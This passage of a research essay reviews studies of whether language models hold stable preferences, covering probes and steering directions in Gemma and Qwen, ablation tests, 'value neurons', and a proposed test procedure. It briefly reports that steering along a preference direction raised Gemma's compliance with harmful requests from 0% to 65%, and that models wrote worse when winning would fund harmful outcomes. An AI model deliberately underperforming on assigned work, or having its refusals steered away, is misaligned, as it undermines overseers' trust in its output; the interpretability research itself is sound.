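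Advice about donations is a lenient test because it is close to the original question. Slama and colleagues also told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate, by less than one percentage point, when the money went to recipients they preferred. One model tended the other way, and the remaining two showed no effect. No model showed an effect on longer tasks that required tools, but the researchers ran too few of these to detect a small effect.

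*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, reports a more direct test. They told each of the seven language models whose held-out choices they had predicted with 94.4% accuracy that it was competing to write the best text, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

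Three other language models judged the texts in pairs without knowing which outcome each writer had been offered. They rated more than half of the 8,400 pairs as ties. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did turning reasoning on in the essay task.

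The models could have written better. When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to make a special effort, the texts improved reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model it was "world-class" rather than just "skilled" also helped. But the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. The judges preferred those texts to texts written with no outcome on offer only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

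That last result complicates the conclusion that preferences do not motivate models. An outcome can affect how well a model writes, at least when developers have probably trained the model not to help bring that outcome about. Training may also explain why ordinary preferences had no such effect, since developers train models to be helpful whoever benefits. A model may therefore work equally hard whatever the outcome and still prefer some outcomes to others.

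Games also provide some evidence. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the final round of several games, where no later move can affect the choice. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself ended up with.

These gaps matter for the argument about AI because forecasts that a capable system will pursue a fixed set of goals concern its behavior. A coherent ranking of nationalities or policies is not yet a goal if it doesn't affect the system's work.

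### A test procedure

The following procedure combines the patient test with the checks that language models require. The numbers are suggestions.

1. **Choose the options.** Take five options that the model should find similar in value, so that the choices are not trivial and the triangle inequality is enough to test for a mixture. Add five cities to compare by population. If the model is just as erratic about the cities, its problem is not specific to preferences.
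2. **Repeat, swap and reword.** Write four versions of the question. Ask about all ten pairs in each version, with each option first, 20 times in separate conversations. This takes 1,600 questions. Decide at random which option comes first in each pair, then reverse them all, so that a habit of picking the first option can't pass for a ranking. Use a setting at which answers can vary, because 20 copies of the same answer are no better than one. For models that reason, do everything with reasoning off and then on.
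3. **Compare with a coin-flipper.** Someone tossing a coin would choose the same option at least 15 times out of 20 in only about 4% of pairs. If the model does no better than this, it has shown no preferences, and passing a transitivity test means nothing.
4. **Test before averaging.** Test each of the eight combinations of wording and order separately, with an allowance for sampling error and a stricter cutoff than 5% because there are eight tests. Then check whether the eight rankings agree. Average them only after that, and report the separate results alongside the average.
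5. **Allow neutral answers.** Run the questions again with "equal" and "depends" as options. Where the model says "equal", improve one option slightly. An indifferent model should now choose it, while one that can't compare the two may still decline.
6. **Put something at stake.** Give the model a job to finish with 100 uses of a tool, and let it swap its assignment for another at a cost of one use per swap. Tell it that it must carry out whichever assignment it ends up with. Keep offering swaps among five assignments. A model with a stable ranking will pay for at most four swaps, because each one moves it up the ranking, while a model whose ranking keeps changing will go on paying.

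Researchers should run the swaps both with and without showing the model a record of its earlier trades. If the model stops wasting its tool uses only when it can read the record, the record is keeping its trades consistent, and the model's preferences may be as unstable as before.

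## Whether language models contain a valuation component

Choices alone may not reveal whether a language model's preferences are stable, but a researcher can also read every number the network computes and change any of them while it runs. If she found a component that computes how much each option is worth, she could remove it and test whether the model still reasons well. This would be a more precise version of the injury in patients with vmPFC damage.

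### A direction that predicts choices

A language model represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, which the network's layers update in turn. In Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the list has 5,376 numbers. A "direction" assigns a weight to each of them. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, and a linear probe is a formula that uses such a score to predict something.

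Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction in a model's activity whose score tracks preference. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and had each model choose one to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From these choices they fitted a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done with events, and they trained a probe to predict that utility from the model's activity just after it had processed the task. For new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For tasks on topics left out of the training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

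An accurate probe may be detecting something other than value. If a model likes mathematics and dislikes harmful requests, a probe could do well just by recognizing the kind of task. Gilg and colleagues therefore changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. By default, the probe scored harmful tasks well below harmless ones. When they told Gemma to play a cruel character, the probe scored the harmful tasks higher. The scores from a probe trained on a separate network that only encodes text did not reverse in this way.

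The researchers also gave the models a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed one sentence, for example from saying that the person was fascinated by talks on AI to saying that the person found them painfully dull. In 36 of 40 such comparisons with Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50. This is good evidence that the direction tracks how the model currently evaluates a task, not just what the task is about.

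### Steering the choice

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a network's internal activity to see how its output changes. Gilg and colleagues added the preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Moving from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one raised Gemma's probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. At these extremes, the change to the activity was only 6% of its typical size at that layer. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

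The researchers chose that 6% limit after looking at the results, but an effect this large hardly depends on it. A more serious limitation is that steering failed in Qwen. The probe predicted Qwen's utilities slightly better than Gemma's, but steering of similar strength moved Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering moved them by only 5 to 17 points, and the effect did not increase steadily with strength. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, and the method may not suit networks like Qwen that send each token through only some of their parts. Still, researchers may not be able to control a model's choices using a direction that predicts them well.

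The direction also isn't dedicated solely to valuation. Its score separates true statements from false ones. Steering Gemma toward higher value raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while steering toward lower value made it refuse some harmless ones. A general signal for "good" or "go ahead" might explain these results just as well as a system for comparing options would.

The same direction partly carries over to other personas the model adopts. The probe trained on the default assistant predicted the cruel persona's utilities with a weak positive correlation of 0.24, even though those utilities have a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's own. Steering controlled the choices of all six personas the researchers tried, moving them from about 5% to 95% on average. But when they trained a sadistic persona into Qwen instead of describing it in a prompt, the probes hardly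 transferred.

One valuation component can apparently serve several preference rankings, so finding one in a language model would not show that the model has stable preferences. A change of persona could change the ranking even if the component worked perfectly.

### Influence without necessity

Steering shows that a direction can influence a choice, but it doesn't show that the choice depends on that direction. Suppose a manager consults ten advisers who usually agree. If one adviser shouts, the manager may follow his advice every time. But if that adviser stays home, the manager still makes the same decision because the other nine give the same advice.

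Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, also treat steering as a test of whether a signal is sufficient to change a choice, and removing or replacing the signal as a test of whether it is necessary. They told Gemma-2-9B to choose 1, 2 or 3 and get as many points as possible, but attached pain to choosing 3 or pleasure to choosing 2. The model almost always avoided 3 when it came with pain. Steering along a pain–pleasure direction shifted the balance between 2 and 3. When they intervened on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, the effect seemed to be spread over many of them. If valuation is spread out like this, removing one part may have little effect.

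Ablation means removing or zeroing part of a network's activity to see what the network can no longer do. To see how it differs from steering, imagine that a token has two numbers, 3 and 4, and that the preference direction gives all its weight to the first. Steering by 2 turns the pair into 5 and 4. Ablation turns it into 0 and 4, which erases whatever the first number carried and leaves the second alone. With a direction v of length 1 and activity h, the two operations are

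Steering: h + c·v

Ablation: h − (h·v)v

where c is the strength of the steering and h·v is the direction's score.

Gilg and colleagues also report an ablation test in an appendix. They removed the preference direction from every token at one or more layers and gave Gemma the choices again. Its usual choice stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more of the choices, leaving 75% to 97% the same.

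So Gemma does not need this direction to choose, although pushing on it controls the choice. Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the computation is distributed over many other directions. Another of their experiments supports this. They removed the direction from recorded activity and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted utilities for similar tasks almost as well as before, but did much worse on topics it had not seen, so the remaining signals seem to be more topic-specific.

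Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that one direction out of 5,376 may be too little to remove. Their random directions matched the preference direction in length but not in how much of the network's activity lay along them. Removing a random direction that carries more activity would do more damage, whatever that direction represents.

They also compared only the most common answer out of three, which is a poor measure of variability. Suppose Gemma normally picks its preferred task from a pair 99% of the time, and ablation lowers this to 97%. It would then pick the other task three times as often, but the majority of three answers would still be the preferred task in 99.7% of pairs. The patients made only about four extra errors per hundred choices, so this test could partly miss a similar deficit.

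The results resemble those from the brain, where recordings and stimulation provide good evidence of a value signal, but damage to a region that carries it has mostly moderate effects on choice.

### Neurons that predict a correct answer

Another experiment did find a small component whose removal impaired a language model, but the damage was to its reasoning. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict from a language model's activity whether the model's answer would be correct. They then kept only the inputs with the largest weights, and fewer than 1% of the inputs predicted success about as well as all of them. They call these inputs "value neurons", though each is a number in the model's activity, not a cell.

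Researchers zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and tested it on the mathematics problems in MATH500. The intact model solved 75.2% of them.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Neurons that Wanda, a standard pruning method, ranks highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
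| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

"Value" here means the expected chance that the model will get the answer right. It is close to the value function that Sutskever described, and it doesn't rank outcomes. Losing it would be more like losing the sense of whether a proof is working than like losing a taste for mangoes. The result therefore only appears to be the opposite of what happens in patients, whose reasoning is largely intact. Xu and colleagues did not test the damaged model's preferences, so nobody knows whether it would still have ranked its options consistently.

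To check whether the damage was specific to reasoning, Xu and colleagues also zeroed value neurons in layer 2 only. Scores fell by 38 points on MATH500, 40 on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems, and 16 on ARC's science questions. On two tests of factual recall, one score rose by 3.6 points and the other fell by 3.0. The researchers take this as a sign that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

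Mathematics may have suffered more than recall because its answers take more steps. A mathematics problem usually takes many steps, and one slip can ruin the answer, while a factual question may need only a few words, so any damage that makes each step slightly less reliable would hurt mathematics more. Zeroing "rogue dimensions", a set of numbers in the same layer that the researchers used as a control, lowered the MATH500 and GSM8K scores by 9 and 11 points but the ARC score by only 2. These drops were smaller, but they ranked the three tests in the same order. A fairer comparison would use reasoning and recall questions that need answers of similar length.

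Xu and colleagues describe the ablations as offering "preliminary insights rather than conclusive causal evidence". The method might select different neurons if they trained it on a different set of the model's answers. The selected neurons may also overlap with numbers that are unusually large throughout the network, and zeroing those could break the model for reasons unrelated to value. It is somewhat reassuring that zeroing known numbers of this kind in layer 2 did far less damage than zeroing the value neurons, but they ran these controls only in that layer.

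### Being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, studied a similar quantity in Qwen3-8B, which is how likely the model's current strategy is to achieve its goal. They used a guessing game in which the model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded. Once the model has inferred the rule, its activity should change at the moment its text satisfies the rule. They defined the value axis as the average difference between the activity before and after that moment.

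On competition mathematics, steering the model toward high value along the axis made it less likely to stop and reconsider, while steering it toward low value made it backtrack more. Steering toward low value also made it write longer code with more comments, which is consistent with lower confidence.

In the test more relevant to preferences, the model chose one word from a short list. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model, each to favor a particular word, and the copies went from picking that word 27% of the time to 88%. After training, the favored word scored highest on the value axis in 36% of trials, up from 21%, when it appeared in the model's own answer, but its score barely changed when it appeared in the user's list of options.

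They then steered the favored word within the user's list, using the original model from before this training. Steering the word toward higher value did not make the model pick it more often. The model picked it most often, about 38% of the time, with almost no steering, and less often with stronger steering in either direction. They conclude that the value axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable an option is.

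A second direction, the "boundary axis", did affect the choice. Steering an option along it made the model pick that option 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Jiang and colleagues built the axis by comparing paragraphs the player wrote just before and just after its first success, and they suspect it encodes how good something is in general.

This need not conflict with the steering results in Gemma, because the two teams were looking for different things. Gilg and colleagues built their direction from choices between options, so we would expect steering with it to change such choices, whereas Jiang and colleagues built theirs from progress toward a goal. A model could easily have both, just as a chess player can know that she is losing and still prefer chess to tennis.

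The size of the difference is harder to interpret. Steering just one of the two tasks in Gemma moved choices by about 50 percentage points, far more than the boundary axis did in Qwen3-8B. But the preference direction also failed in a Qwen model, so part of the gap may come from the models rather than the directions. Building both directions in the same model and steering the same choices would show whether it does.

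Confidence and preference may also be partly connected. When Jiang and colleagues told the trained models to use their favored word in variable names, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as they did when steered toward high value. Training a model to like a word had apparently also made it more confident in an unrelated task that contained the word.

### How ablation differs from a brain lesion

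Ablating part of a language model avoids several problems that make the patient studies hard to interpret. Researchers can compare the damaged model with the same model before the damage, whereas neurologists have to compare patients with other people. Researchers can also put back what they removed and repeat the experiment thousands of times.

A stroke destroys cells and connections that may serve many purposes, whereas removing a direction blocks one signal but leaves the components that produced it intact. Later layers may also recompute the signal from other information. Removing a direction is therefore more like giving a drug that blocks one kind of message, while a brain lesion is more like deleting a large block of the network. Because of this difference, a small effect in Gemma cannot show that the vmPFC matters little, nor can the effects of vmPFC damage show how much the direction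 matters in Gemma.

Most patients also had months or years to adapt before anyone tested them, while researchers test an ablated model before it can adapt. All else being equal, that should make the model's deficit larger than a patient's. Researchers could imitate recovery by training the damaged model a little more, on text unrelated to preferences, and then testing it again.

### The missing experiment

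No published study seems to have removed a model's preference signals and then measured both its reasoning and the variability and transitivity of its choices. Gilg and colleagues came closest with their ablation, but they measured only whether the usual choice changed.

1. **Find all the directions.** Start with Gemma-3-27B, where steering works. Train a probe on fitted utilities, remove its direction from the recorded activity, train another, and repeat until new probes can no longer predict the utilities. Keep some tasks aside for the later tests.
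2. **Remove them together.** Remove all of these directions at every layer from the point where they appear, so that later layers cannot easily restore them. Set each score to its average instead of zero, because, as Bianco and Shiller note, some interventions push a network outside its normal range. Then train a fresh probe on the damaged model to check that the information is really gone.
3. **Add matched controls.** In other runs, remove the same number of random directions that carry as much activity. Also remove directions that predict something unrelated to preference, such as the length of a task. These runs play the part of the frontal controls in the patient studies.
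4. **Test the choices.** Use the test procedure for stable preferences before and after each ablation, and report variability and transitivity separately.
5. **Test reasoning.** Use mathematics and other problems with several steps, along with factual questions that need equally long answers. Include comparisons of fact, such as which of two cities is larger, in the same format as the choices.
6. **Turn reasoning on.** Repeat the choices while the model writes out its thoughts first, with the ablation still in force.

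The controls matter because a component can look important and still fail this kind of check. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, studied internal features that distinguish a model trained on mathematics from the same model before that training. The features reappeared when they repeated the analysis from different random starting points. But removing these features had an effect on the model's mathematics that was not detectably different from the effect of removing random features of matched size.

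The model also needs to be tested before ablation, because intact models are not perfectly consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports significant violations of a condition called strong stochastic transitivity in every combination of model and dataset. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, this condition requires it to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A researcher who tested only the damaged model could mistake such violations for an effect of the damage.

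That condition is stricter than the triangle inequality. The lecturer who always chose the nearer meeting place would fail it, though each of her choices followed a ranking. More such failures after ablation could therefore mean that the model was switching between rankings more often.

### What the possible results would mean

Each result would affect step 4 of the argument about AI, the claim that coherence needs a valuation system that reasoning cannot replace. The table assumes that the matched controls have little effect.

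| Choices after ablation | Reasoning after ablation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Less stable or less transitive | Intact | The model has a separate valuation component, and intact reasoning does not automatically make up for its loss |
| Unchanged | Intact | Coherent choices do not depend on the directions removed |
| Less stable or less transitive | Worse | Valuation and reasoning share machinery, or the ablation was too crude |
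| Unchanged | Worse | The directions matter for reasoning but not for coherent choices |
| Different but equally consistent | Intact | The component affects what the model prefers, not whether its preferences fit together |

The first result would most closely match the usual account of the patients. It would support step 4 much more strongly if the choices stayed unstable when the model could reason before answering. If reasoning made them stable again, it could replace the component but would take extra time, as Sutskever suggested for value functions. That would weaken step 4, but the component might still matter in practice because people often use models without giving them time to reason.

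How the choices became unstable would also be informative. If the model went from choosing one task 95% of the time to choosing each task about half the time, it would have something like Damasio's "hopelessly flat" landscape. If it chose firmly within each conversation but differently from one conversation to the next, its landscape would be "too shifty". If it developed fixed cycles, it would show a pattern that Yu and colleagues looked for in patients and did not find.

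No change would be the hardest result to interpret. It would count against a separate valuation component only if new probes could no longer find any trace of the utilities. Otherwise the model might be using signals the researchers had missed, as may have happened when Gilg and colleagues removed a single direction.

If removing part of a language model impaired both its reasoning and the coherence of its choices, that would fit the view that coherence comes with general intelligence. To test this further, researchers could remove less and less of the model until reasoning recovered, then check whether the choices recovered at the same point. If the choices were still unstable, the two abilities would be at least partly separable.

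All of these tests would use a model that had already formed its preferences in training, much as the patients had formed theirs before their injuries. Step 5 also concerns systems that might never have a valuation component. To test that, researchers could train a small model from the start while suppressing any direction that came to predict its choices, and see whether its choices still became consistent. This would be difficult, because the same information might keep reappearing in other forms during training. If it always did, that would suggest that training tends to produce a value signal without anyone designing one.
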